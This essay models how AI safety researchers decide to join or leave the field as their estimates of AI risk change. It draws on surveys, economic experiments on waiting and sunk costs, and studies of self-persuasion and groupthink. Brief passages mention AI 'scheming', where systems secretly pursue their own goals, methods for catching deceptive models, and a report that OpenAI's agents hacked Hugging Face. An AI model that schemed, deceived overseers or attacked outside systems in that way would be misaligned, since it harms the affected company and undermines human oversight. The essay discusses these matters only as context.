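Real estimates are not spread evenly from 0 to 40%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI researchers' answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives an average of 18.2% across 1,489 answers to three versions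 of the question. Of the respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The survey's average is close to the imagined pool's 20%, but only half of its respondents give estimates of 10% or higher, compared with three quarters of the imagined pool. A minority with very high estimates pulls the survey's average up. The survey is an imperfect stand-in for the candidate pool because only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and its authors think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

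A rough pool of 4,000 with this shape has 1,960 people spread evenly below 10%, 1,000 between 10% and 25%, and 1,040 between 25% and 62.5%. The upper limit of 62.5% is the one that gives the right average. With everyone's thresholds back at 15% and 7%, the results are:

| | Evenly spread pool | Survey-shaped pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate in the pool | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Free switching at 10% | 3,000 members, 25.0% | 2,040 members, 30.9% |
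| Band, after long wandering | 2,900 members, 25.4% | 2,046 members, 30.7% |
| Members who would not join today | 14% | 17% |
| Only those above 15% | 2,500 members, 27.5% | 1,707 members, 34.5% |
| After a 5-point scare | 3,000 members, 25.0% | 2,040 members, 30.9% |
| After an 8-point scare | 3,300 members, 23.5% | 2,628 members, 25.9% |

The band still changes the long-run average very little, but now lowers it slightly. More people are just below the break-even estimate than just above it, so the band keeps slightly more people in the field than it keeps out (about 110 against 104), and those it keeps in have the lowest estimates in the field. The band raised the average in the evenly spread pool, so the direction of the effect depends on how estimates are spread across the pool.

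Members' average estimate of AI risk is now about 12 points higher than the pool's, up from 5. The break-even estimate accounts for the whole gap, because people below it now make up about half of the pool and have very low estimates.

A passing scare has a lasting effect on the field, and a larger scare has a stronger one. The first 5 points of a scare add 333 lasting members, and the next 3 add another 588 because they draw in the many people with estimates below 10%. An 8-point scare enlarges this field by more than half and lowers its average estimate by almost 9 points.

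The real pool may respond even more abruptly than the rough pool, which spreads people smoothly. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, and the median answer to the survey's general question was exactly 10%. If several hundred candidates really hold estimates of 10%, a 4-point scare would bring none of them into the field, but a 5-point scare would bring in all of them, and they would stay after it passed.

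## What happens when news lowers everyone's estimate

A passing scare leaves the imagined field larger than it was. Lasting good news works through the exit threshold instead, and most of its effect on the headcount comes late. Take the pool of 4,000 in its long-run state, with 2,900 members whose estimates average 25.4%, and let a reassuring result lower every estimate by 5 points. (As before, results for the pool are original calculations from made-up inputs.)

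If switching were free, everyone who had been between 10% and 15% would fall below break-even and leave, which is 500 of 3,000 members, or 17%. The other 2,500 would have estimates between 10% and 35%, averaging 22.5%. Each of them would have lowered their estimate by 5 points, but the field's average would have fallen by only 2.5 points, from 25.0%, because the people who left had the lowest estimates.

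With the band, a member leaves only if her new estimate is below 7%, so she must have started below 12%. Few members did, since most people with estimates that low are outsiders. Only 156 leave, about 5% of the field. After they leave, the field's average estimate is 21.3%, down 4.1 points.

The band therefore steadies the headcount and makes the average follow the news more closely.

The number of people who leave grows with the square of the fall in estimates, for falls of up to 8 points, the width of the band. A 2-point fall leads 25 people to leave, a 5-point fall 156, and an 8-point fall 400, or 14% of the field. Several small pieces of good news in quick succession therefore lead as many people to leave as one large piece of the same total size, but nearly all of them leave after the last few pieces.

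The effect also depends on the field's age. If the field is young and only the 2,500 people above 15% have joined, a 5-point fall leaves the least worried of them at 10%, so nobody leaves and the average drops by the full 5 points. Even news that halved every estimate would leave them all at 7.5% or above. In the long-run pool, 11% of members would leave after the same news, and a third would leave under free switching. The real field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so it is probably closer to the young field, where estimates could fall a long way before anyone left as a result.

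### The years after the news

After the news, the remaining members' estimates are closer to 7%, the point at which they would leave. In the long-run pool, 244 of them have estimates below break-even, up from 56, and 27% have estimates too low for them to join today. If their estimates keep moving by about 2 points a year, many will eventually fall to 7%.

Recruitment reacts faster. Before the news, about 25 outsiders a year rose to 15% and joined, balancing the 25 members a year who fell to 7% and left. Afterwards no outsider is above 10%, so almost nobody joins in the first year. The table assumes that the 5-point drop lasts across the whole pool, while individual estimates keep fluctuating.

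| Time after the news | Members | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2,900 | 25.4% |
| At once | 2,744 | 21.3% |
| 1 year | 2,620 | 21.9% |
| 3 years | 2,520 | 22.3% |
| 5 years | 2,460 | 22.6% |
| Long run | 2,400 | 22.9% |

The field eventually loses 500 members, the same number it would have lost in a day if switching were free, so the band only delays the departures. As the least worried members leave, the average estimate rises by 1.6 points, although the pool has received no alarming evidence. A yearly survey of the field would make it look as if the effect of the good news were fading.

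In the real field, fewer candidates need not mean fewer recruits, because places are scarce. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme. If reassuring news deterred nine in ten applicants, about 220 would still be competing for those places. The cohort might be weaker, but a headcount would not show that. The number of applicants should fall well before the number of people in the field does.

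### When most people have low estimates

How far the average falls also depends on how widely estimates are spread within the pool. In one limiting case, free switching leaves the average unchanged.

In this pool, the number of people at each estimate shrinks by the same proportion with every additional point, so the distribution has an *exponential tail*. If the number of people at estimate x is proportional to e^(−x/m), people above any cut-off exceed it by an average of m points. With m = 15 and a break-even estimate of 10%, members' estimates average 25%.

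Lowering every estimate by 5 points moves the whole curve to the left. For an exponential curve, that is the same as removing an equal proportion of people at every level:

members after ÷ members before = e^(−5/m) = 0.72

So 28% of members leave, and the average estimate of those who remain is still 10 + 15, or 25%. Each of them is less worried than before, but a survey of the field would find the same average.

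Real estimates may be close to this pattern. With m = 15, about 51% of the pool puts the risk at 10% or more, as in the latest AI Impacts survey. But only 19% puts it at 25% or more, compared with 26% in the survey.

The next table applies the same 5-point fall to three pools, including the rough survey-shaped one.

| Pool | Free switching: share who leave | Free switching: average | Band: share who leave | Band: average |
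|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 17% | 25.0% → 22.5% | 5% | 25.4% → 21.3% |
| Survey-shaped | 16% | 30.9% → 29.5% | 9% | 30.7% → 27.7% |
| Exponential | 28% | 25.0% → 25.0% | 11% | 25.6% → 22.5% |

In all three pools, the gap between the entry and exit thresholds keeps more people in the field, and the average estimate among members reflects more of the news. The difference is largest in the exponential pool, where a survey of members would show no change if people could switch freely and a drop of about 3 of the 5 points if they could not.

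### News that settles the question

Two reassuring results can lower members' estimates by the same amount but affect their careers differently, because members who expect to learn nothing more leave at a higher estimate. With the costs from the worked example, the exit threshold rises from 7% to 9.8% for a member who comes to expect no further change in her estimate. A member whose estimate has fallen to 8% would therefore stay after ordinary good news but leave if she thinks the news has settled the question.

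The table shows what happens after the same 5-point fall if members also change their minds about how much they still have to learn.

| Yearly movement expected after the news (at an estimate of 10%) | Leave below | Share who leave | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5.8% | 3% | 20.9% |
| 2 points, as before | 7.0% | 5% | 21.3% |
| 1 point | 8.0% | 8% | 21.6% |
| None | 9.8% | 13% | 22.4% |

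If the news settles the question, the field's members behave almost as if switching were free. If a result reassures people but also opens new questions, fewer members leave than after the plain 5-point fall.

News can also remove the uncertainty without changing anyone's estimate. About 50 members with estimates below 9.8% then leave. But the entry threshold also drops from 15% to 10.6%, so about 120 outsiders who had been waiting to learn more join, and the field grows.

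An estimate is "settled", as in the last row, if the person expects no further evidence while she still has career decisions to make. She might believe, for example, that only building the dangerous system would be informative. Someone at 10% who expects to learn the truth one day must expect her estimate to move again, to 0 or 100%. Most good news about AI safety is unlikely to settle estimates in this sense. A dependable method for catching deceptive models would lower many people's estimates, but they would immediately want to know whether it works on the next generation of models.

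### News that reaches only some people

A new result rarely changes everyone's estimate equally. If half the pool lowers its estimates by 10 points and the other half ignores the news, the average change is the same as if everyone had lowered theirs by 5 points, but 300 members leave instead of 156. The average estimate falls to 22.4% instead of 21.3%. Uneven reactions make more people leave because departures grow faster than the size of the fall in estimates.

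The same news can lower people's estimates by very different amounts even if nobody is stubborn. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, gave 0.12%. Suppose both groups see a result that is four times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the first group's estimate should fall to about 6%, a drop of 14 points, and the second group's to 0.03%, a drop of less than a tenth of a point.

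It also matters whether the news reaches members or outsiders. A technical result discussed mainly inside the field would lower members' estimates, while outsiders with estimates near 15% kept joining at the usual rate. Some of these newcomers would learn of the result in their first month, lower their estimates to 10%, and stay, though they would not have joined had they known it earlier. If only outsiders hear the news, nobody leaves because of it, but recruitment stops and the field shrinks by about 25 people a year at first. Members' average estimate would hardly change, and to outsiders they would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

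### News that people expect to be reversed

If a week of good news lowers Ruth's estimate by 5 points, but she expects half of that drop to reverse by spring, her considered estimate has fallen by only 2.5 points, and she should base her career decisions on that estimate. If everyone in the pool were like her, a survey that week would show a 5-point fall, but only 39 members, about 1%, would leave.

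A false reassurance that people believe has a lasting effect. In the long-run pool, 156 members leave when estimates drop by 5 points. When estimates return to their old values, these people are between 7% and 12%, which is too low to rejoin. The field now has 2,744 members with an average estimate of 26.3%, so it is smaller and more worried than before the news, although the evidence is the same. About 70 of those who left would still be out of the field after three years.

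### Surveys of safety researchers

Nobody seems to have published a survey that follows the risk estimates of the same AI safety researchers from year to year, so the available figures each describe a single point in time. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes a 2021 survey of safety researchers. Their median probability was 20% for an existential catastrophe from too little technical research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in the field gave a median of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

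The earlier and later estimates came from different people answering different questions, so they don't establish that the field's median barely moved in five years of startling progress in AI. One critic objected that the organisers of the 2026 meeting had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular set of views, and the published figures cover only the guests who agreed to share their answers.

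The band would be hard to detect even with two well-designed surveys. When everyone's estimate falls by 5 points, the average falls by 4.1 points in the model with the band and 2.5 points without it, a difference of 1.6 points. The answers of those 59 leaders had a standard deviation of 24 points. With that much variation, telling the two versions apart at the usual standard of evidence would take about 1,800 random respondents in each survey, and the 2025 count found only about 1,100 people in the entire field.

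Surveying the same people every year, including those who leave, would avoid most of this problem and show the full 5-point fall. The average among current members would fall by less, and the difference between the two falls would measure how much sorting had occurred.

AI Impacts has the longest run of comparable answers, but its surveys cover AI researchers in general. According to its *FAQ*, it keeps its questions almost identical so that it can report changes over time, and answers are sensitive to how a question is phrased. The average estimate was 14% in 2022, between 14% and 19.4% in 2023 depending on the phrasing, and 18.2% in the December 2024 survey. These averages don't appear to show a fall for the model to explain. Each round also draws a new sample of researchers, so the average can change without anyone changing their mind.

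### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly answer questions about AI. In the first round, in summer 2025, forecasters estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. When they answered again in April and May 2026, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

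These answers concern impact, which could be good or bad, so they cannot stand in for risk estimates. But over nine eventful months, individual forecasts moved in different directions. Of the participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. If risk estimates behave the same way, the example in which each person's estimate changes independently is more realistic than the one in which news moves everyone together.

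The same panel has given risk estimates only once so far, in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. In 2025, a critic of the panel's design argued that its slow scenario already described systems close to human level, so 2% may not be these experts' estimate for a world where progress stalls.

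These conditional forecasts let us convert news about when powerful AI will arrive into changes in risk estimates. If we treat rapid and slow progress as the only two possibilities, each 10 points of probability that someone moves from rapid to slow lowers her risk estimate by 0.8 points. Lowering it by 5 points would require moving more than 60 points of probability.

### When the expected dates moved later

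Such a shift in timing happened in 2025. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when someone will announce the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. Their forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. This change was modest compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In August 2025, the middle half of their distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041 (Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020).

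People inside AI safety moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports when two of its forecasters thought the chance of AGI would reach 50%. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's date moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Neither left the field. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated before 2028. It also describes a reasonable case that the year's evidence raised the chance of this happening by 2033, though it concludes that other evidence outweighs that case. Still, news can make the next few years look safer without doing the same for the next ten.

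Later AGI dates probably did lower some risk estimates, but not by much. Someone with the median expert's conditional forecasts who cut her probability of rapid progress from 50% to 30% would have lowered her risk estimate from 6% to 4.4%. A 1.6-point fall across the long-run pool would lead 16 of its 2,900 members to leave. More worried people's estimates would have fallen further. Someone who puts the risk at 40% with rapid progress and 8% with slow would fall from 24% to 17.6%, but she would still be above the entry threshold and have no reason to leave. Dates and risk estimates were also only weakly correlated among the 59 leaders (−0.25), with those who expected AGI sooner tending to give higher estimates.

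Longer timelines may also reduce the good done by a year of work, but they give newcomers more time to make up for what they gave up to enter the field. For somebody halfway through a fellowship, the extra time could well have mattered more.

### What the headcount did

MATS took applications for summer 2026 until 18 January, when the Metaculus date was at about its latest. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the largest cohort in the programme's history, so recruitment did not collapse, but it is harder to say whether it dipped. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of those who began an application. For summer 2026, it made 120 offers to 2,200 applicants, or about 5.5%. A fall in applications would raise the rate, but so would adding places, which MATS did.

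MATS (2026) reported in the spring that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety, and a later advertisement gives 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The second group adds the 2025 graduates, who finished while expected dates for advanced AI were moving later but had also had the least time to find a job. Without separate figures for the older graduates, the five-point difference doesn't show that anyone left. There is also no full count of the field for 2026.

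The reassurance didn't last long enough to test much. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded in July, Wiblin says the mood had reversed while he was finishing his January episode. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. One reason for the earlier pessimism was Wiblin's view in January that much of the recent progress had come from giving models more time to think, which would soon become too expensive. By July he had taken part of that argument back, after an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that the cost of a successful task had stayed at about 3% of what a human would charge. On balance, his expected date for AGI had moved about a year earlier.

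Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the Metaculus question gives a date of September 2032, more than a year earlier than the January figure. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Someone in the field who began looking for other work in October 2025 would barely have finished applying before the forecasts moved earlier. Anyone who waited would have avoided the cost of leaving and returning, even if they stayed only because they disliked applying for jobs.

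Most of the other news in 2026 was alarming. Wiblin describes a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for international work on ways to manage the speed of AI development. Soon after he recorded the episode, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such events test the entry threshold. In the long-run pool, a 5-point rise brings in 156 people, as many as a 5-point fall drives out, compared with 500 under free switching. But a real increase of that size would be difficult to detect, because the field was already growing by several hundred people a year and the number who join depends heavily on how many places there are.

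## When people stay too long, or change their estimate to fit

The imagined members join at 15%, leave at 7%, and weigh evidence impartially. Real people may stay longer than the model recommends, or the job may change what they believe. Either way, the field could keep nearly all its staff after good news, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from sensible patience. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility on AI safety researchers, but economists have run experiments on waiting and studied when firms give up.

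### Learning when to enter

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, studied the entry decision using a computer game played by 69 students in California. In each of 80 rounds, a student saw the cost of an investment and a line showing its value, which started at the cost and moved about five times a second. The student could click a button to earn the current value minus the cost. The opportunity could vanish at any moment and lasted half a minute to a minute on average.

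The best strategy is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain percentage, called the *waiting premium*. This premium depends on how far the value jumps and how soon the opportunity tends to vanish. Each student played one of four versions. The table compares the best premium with the average premium students required.

| Best premium | Students, first 20 rounds | Students, last 20 rounds |
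|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% |

The students understood from the start that waiting was worth something, and they waited longer in the versions where they should have, but at first they bought too early in all four. They improved by raising their premium after buying too soon and lowering it after missing an opportunity. The 80% in the last row combines students who by then were waiting far too long with others who were not waiting long enough. The published version, *Learning to wait* (2009), reports the same pattern.

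Someone considering AI safety is like a student in the first round of the game, because she makes the choice only once or twice in her life and rarely finds out what would have happened if she had waited. In the worked example, the entry threshold of 15% is 1.5 times the break-even estimate of 10%, a ratio similar to those in the two middle versions of the game. If she fell short of the best premium by as much as the students in those versions did in their first 20 rounds, she would join at about 13%.

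### Holding on to a losing project

People make the opposite mistake when deciding whether to exit. In *Holding on for too long*, Sandri, Schade and colleagues (2010) asked entrepreneurs and other people when they would abandon a project. Most seemed to understand the value of waiting, but they held on to a losing project even longer than the theory recommends. The entrepreneurs behaved much like the others.

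Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2012), in *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, repeated the design with 63 German farmers. Each farmer received an imaginary project that paid 1,000 points at first. In each of ten later periods, its income was equally likely to rise or fall by a fixed amount, 200 points for some farmers and 500 for others. A farmer could sell the project at any time for 11,000 points but could never buy it back. At the experiment's interest rate of 10%, the sale money would earn 1,100 points a period, more than the project's initial income, so by a simple comparison of present values a farmer should sell almost at once.

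A farmer who allows for the chance of recovery should hold on for longer. With swings of 500 points, someone indifferent to risk should at first tolerate an income as low as 495. After adjusting for each farmer's attitude to risk, the researchers calculated that the best time to sell was period 4.4 on average, but the farmers sold in period 6.2. They sold too late in 52% of the 1,260 rounds and too early in 22%.

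The theory of waiting therefore explains most but not all of the delay. The rest cannot be a sunk-cost fallacy, because the farmers had paid nothing for their projects. A rule of thumb may be enough to explain it, since simulated farmers who sold after two losses in a row missed the best date by about as much as the real ones did. The incentives were also weak, because only one farmer, drawn at random, received money for this part of the experiment (300 to 1,000 euros).

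Other experiments give conflicting results about which people delay. In *A lab test on the decision not to decide*, Schade and Snir found that a person's aversion to risk and usual way of handling difficult decisions help predict whether they postpone. *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures*, a 2025 thesis with 422 participants, casts doubt on whether risk attitudes or optimism explain when people exit.

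If people join too early and leave too late, the whole band moves down. Suppose everyone in the evenly spread pool of 4,000 joins at 13% and leaves at 5%. (This and later results for the pool are again original calculations from made-up inputs.) In the long run, these two mistakes make the field larger, with 3,100 members instead of 2,900, and slightly less worried, with an average estimate of 24.4% instead of 25.4%. A 5-point fall in everyone's estimate has the same effect as before, because the band is just as wide.

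### Firms that stay

Laboratory choices take minutes and have low stakes, but O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, studied real exits among 16,447 American public companies between 1985 and 2003. Their data contain 167,795 records, one for each line of business in each year, and about 2.4% of these ended with the company leaving the industry.

Dixit argued that firms stay because they might otherwise have to pay to enter again. If so, uncertainty should deter exit only where entry is expensive, and O'Brien and Folta found this pattern. They treated sunk costs as high where the industry spent heavily on research, the company spent more on research than its rivals, and its other businesses were unrelated. Such companies were about 93% less likely to exit a very unpredictable industry than a very predictable one. Where sunk costs were low, uncertainty made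 exit slightly more likely.

Managers who stayed only because they couldn't bear to write off past spending would have no obvious reason to care how unpredictable the industry was, so the result is good evidence that firms respond to the value of waiting. It doesn't show that they wait for the right length of time, because a company that always left two years late could produce the same pattern. Firms also have directors and shareholders who can ask why they are still losing money, while Ruth may have nobody to ask her that kind of question.

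The paper gives the example of Intel, which made its name in memory chips but left the main memory-chip market in 1985 and moved its manufacturing and research skills into microprocessors. Because the two businesses were similar, Intel gave up little by leaving, and it later became a leading maker of another kind of memory. An AI safety researcher who takes a commercial job testing AI models similarly keeps most of her skills in use, so she has less reason to stay as a precaution than someone who would go back to a bank.

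### Money and effort already spent

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the standard experiments on the sunk-cost fallacy. In one, a university theatre sold season tickets to 60 people, randomly charging each either the full price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid in full attended 4.1 on average, compared with 3.3 in both discounted groups. Because the prices were random, a greater love of theatre can't explain the difference. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly.

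Another of their questions produced a much larger effect. Respondents imagined running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last million to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using a million dollars to develop the same plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. But the two versions may not have offered the same thing, because respondents could reasonably trust that a million dollars will complete a plane that is 90% built and doubt that it will produce one from nothing.

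McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) use arguments of this kind in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* to defend people who take past spending into account. Past spending can be a sign that a project is close to success. Quitting can hurt a person's reputation, since colleagues hesitate to rely on someone who abandons things. Past spending also uses up money and time, which leaves fewer alternatives. Ruth cannot become a surgeon as easily at 40 as she could have at 25, whether or not she spent the intervening years well.

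These defences fit a career better than they fit theatre tickets. The price a person happened to pay for a season ticket is no evidence of how good the plays will be, so some sunk-cost fallacy probably exists, though it may be small. O'Brien and Folta report that Friedman and colleagues looked for it in the laboratory in 2007 and, after a good deal of effort, found only a weak and erratic effect.

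Even a strong sunk-cost effect would barely change Ruth's behaviour in the model. If she feels that leaving would throw away all 1.2 years of sacrifice she spent getting in, she acts as if leaving cost 1.65 years instead of 0.45. This lowers her exit threshold only from 7% to about 6.2%, because thresholds respond weakly to costs. If the feeling also fades, as it seemed to among the theatregoers, it should discourage newer members from leaving more than it does veterans.

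### Beliefs that suit the job

A member can also avoid an uncomfortable choice by changing her estimate. Akerlof and Dickens (1982), in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, modeled this for workers in dangerous jobs. They assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and keep a belief once they have adopted it.

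In the model, fear is unpleasant, so a worker in a dangerous job may persuade himself that it is safe. Later, protective equipment goes on sale at a price worth paying, but he doesn't buy it because he thinks he doesn't need it. He adopts this belief only if the relief from fear outweighs the harm from the bad decision it may lead to. A law that requires the equipment can leave workers better off, even though none would have chosen to buy it.

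The closest equivalent in AI is a well-paid engineer at a company that builds powerful models, who has a motive to think them safe. Ruth, who accepts lower pay because she thinks the danger is serious, has the opposite motive, since a low estimate would mean that her sacrifice achieves little. But she also has a motive to lower her estimate, because believing in a 30% chance of catastrophe is frightening. Which motive is stronger probably differs from person to person.

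Under the model, self-persuasion should inflate the estimates of committed members more readily than it keeps people in the field after their evidence has collapsed. A member whose evidence supports an estimate of 25% would stay anyway, so inflating it to 30% doesn't affect her career decision. For a member whose evidence supports only 4%, the good she can expect to do makes up for 40% of what she gives up by staying, a net loss of $78,000 a year for someone who gives up $130,000.

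In 1968, the psychologists Knox and Inkster asked 141 people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a scale from 1 to 7. Those about to place a $2 bet averaged 3.5, and those who had placed one in the previous 30 seconds averaged 4.8. Placing the bet had given them no new information about the horses. We can conclude little from the experiment about whether such confidence lasts for years or survives steady evidence against it.

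An experiment with managers is closer to Ruth's case. O'Brien and Folta report that Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) examined why managers persist with failing new products and found that a biased reading of new information explained it, while involvement in the original decision to launch did not. O'Brien and Folta object that the product's prospects were uncertain and its market was growing faster than expected, so some optimism may have been reasonable.

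### A field where everyone knows everyone

Friends and colleagues can change a person's estimate of AI risk even if she isn't trying to justify her job. A critical article in Transformer describes researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area whose close friends, housemates and partners work in the same field, often in the same few buildings. The field's funding also comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder.

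The article quotes a paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. Its authors warn that researchers worried about AI may over-interpret evidence in favour of rogue behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group writes most papers on the subject. They see "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'", and compare the subject with ape language research fifty years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did.

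A newcomer who doubts the danger may also find it harder to enter the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. People who know each other have often read the same arguments, so hiring through acquaintances could narrow the range of risk estimates in the field without changing anyone's mind.

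Companies may instead pull risk estimates downward. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that OpenAI staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. None of this evidence measures anyone's risk estimate, but it gives reasons to suspect social pressure on estimates, which need not be upward everywhere.

### Or members know more

Members who become more worried after joining may be responding to evidence. They work with AI systems every day, read unpublished results, and talk to people who have thought about the problem for a decade. If the evidence is alarming, the people who see most of it should be the most alarmed. The estimates of outsiders who have never looked closely may be the mistaken ones, as Carlsmith's own estimate was before he examined what it implied.

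People who reason well cannot expect learning to raise their own estimates on average, so what newcomers learn by working in the field should raise some estimates and lower others, with an average change of zero. Self-persuasion, however, can shift the average. Anyone measuring the average change has to include people who leave the field, because those whose estimates fall are the most likely to leave.

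An average rise among all newcomers would still not settle the matter, because it could mean that outsiders had been too relaxed. The end of a job is more revealing. Suppose a grant runs out and a researcher goes back to her old profession, although her view of AI hasn't changed. She still knows everything she learned, but she no longer has a sacrifice to justify. If people in her position lower their estimates within a year or two, and members who kept their grants do not, then the job was probably holding the estimates up. (Leaving also means seeing fewer colleagues, so this test can't separate a wish to justify the work from social pressure.)

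### Adding a pull to the model

In the simplest case, joining the field raises every member's estimate by a fixed amount. Suppose this puts members 3 percentage points above what their evidence supports, while outsiders judge correctly. People still join when the evidence supports 15%, but their estimates then rise to 18%. They leave when their estimates fall to 7%, which now happens only when the evidence supports 4%.

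In the long run this field has 3,050 members with an average estimate of 27.6%, compared with 20% in the pool. Of that 7.6-point gap, 3 points come from the pull and 4.6 from differences in who joins and stays. An outsider who treats the members' average as expert opinion would have to correct for both.

But the fixed pull hardly affects the response to good news, because members who are always 3 points too worried still lower their estimates when the evidence is reassuring. When every estimate falls by 5 points, 114 members leave and the average falls to 23.3%, a drop of 4.3 points.

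Pressure to agree with colleagues also has less effect than one might expect. Suppose each member moves a fifth of the way from her own estimate towards the field's average. This raises the lowest estimates and lowers the highest. The least worried members then stay in the field longer, so the average is 24.2%, about a point lower than without the pressure. After the 5-point fall, 148 members leave and the average drops to 20.1%, because colleagues have heard the news too and their average also falls. Pressure to agree would hold estimates up if one member learned something reassuring and the others didn't.

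Two other kinds of self-persuasion affect how members respond to new evidence. In the first, a member accepts reassuring evidence only until her estimate falls to 10%, her break-even estimate for staying. If her estimate was already below 10%, it doesn't change. Nobody leaves, but the average estimate still falls by 4.7 points, because most members started far above 10% and could accept the evidence without losing their reason to stay.

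In the second version, members discount good news at every level, perhaps because they find fault with each reassuring paper and check the alarming ones less carefully. If they accept a fifth of the news, their estimates fall by 1 point instead of 5. Six of the 2,900 leave, and the average drops from 25.4% to 24.4%. Only this version leaves both the headcount and the average almost unchanged.

### What each version predicts after good news

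The table shows how each field responds to the same news when the pool is evenly spread. The news shifts the estimate of anyone who reads it correctly by 5 points. Each field starts in its long-run state, except the last two. Those start from the ordinary field with a band, and their members begin to resist only when the news arrives. The last column tracks everyone who was a member before the news, including those who then leave.

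| Version | Members who leave at once | Average among members | Fall in the same people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free switching | 17% | 25.0% → 22.5% | 5 points |
| Band alone | 5% | 25.4% → 21.3% | 5 points |
| Band, members always 3 points too high | 4% | 27.6% → 23.3% | about 5 points |
| Band, members lean towards colleagues | 5% | 24.2% → 20.1% | about 5 points |
| Band, estimates stop at break-even | none | 25.4% → 20.8% | 4.7 points |
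| Band, members discount most good news | 0.2% | 25.4% → 24.4% | 1 point |

A headcount can distinguish free switching from the other cases, but it can't distinguish those cases from one another. A field that barely shrinks after good news could consist of patient people or of people who refuse to accept the news. The average risk estimate helps more. If answers vary as much as they did among the leaders polled in February 2026, distinguishing the table's second row from its last row would take two surveys with roughly 460 random respondents each, or about two fifths of the field as counted in 2025.

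Any such survey also needs a benchmark for how far estimates should have fallen, and the best available is a group that sees the same evidence with less at stake. Fellowships reject many applicants who are nearly as good as those they accept, so a programme could ask everyone on its shortlist for an estimate of AI risk when they apply and every year afterwards. If reassuring news lowers the rejected applicants' estimates by 5 points and the fellows' by 1, either the fellows are discounting the news or they have private reasons to think it less reassuring than it looks.

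Members could remove some of that doubt by each writing down, before the results of a major experiment come in, how far a good result would lower their estimate and how far a bad one would raise it. If they then accept the bad results in full but find new objections to the good ones, others can see the discounting without knowing the true risk.

Forecasts of near-term events offer another check, because they can soon be compared with what happened. Researchers could ask members and comparable outsiders for the probability of a particular kind of AI failure within a year, and later score both groups. If members know more, their forecasts should be more accurate. If the job inflates their worries, they should expect more failures than happen. Good scores on one-year questions would not prove that a member's estimate of catastrophe is sound, but a long record of overestimating failures would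 be a reason to lower it.
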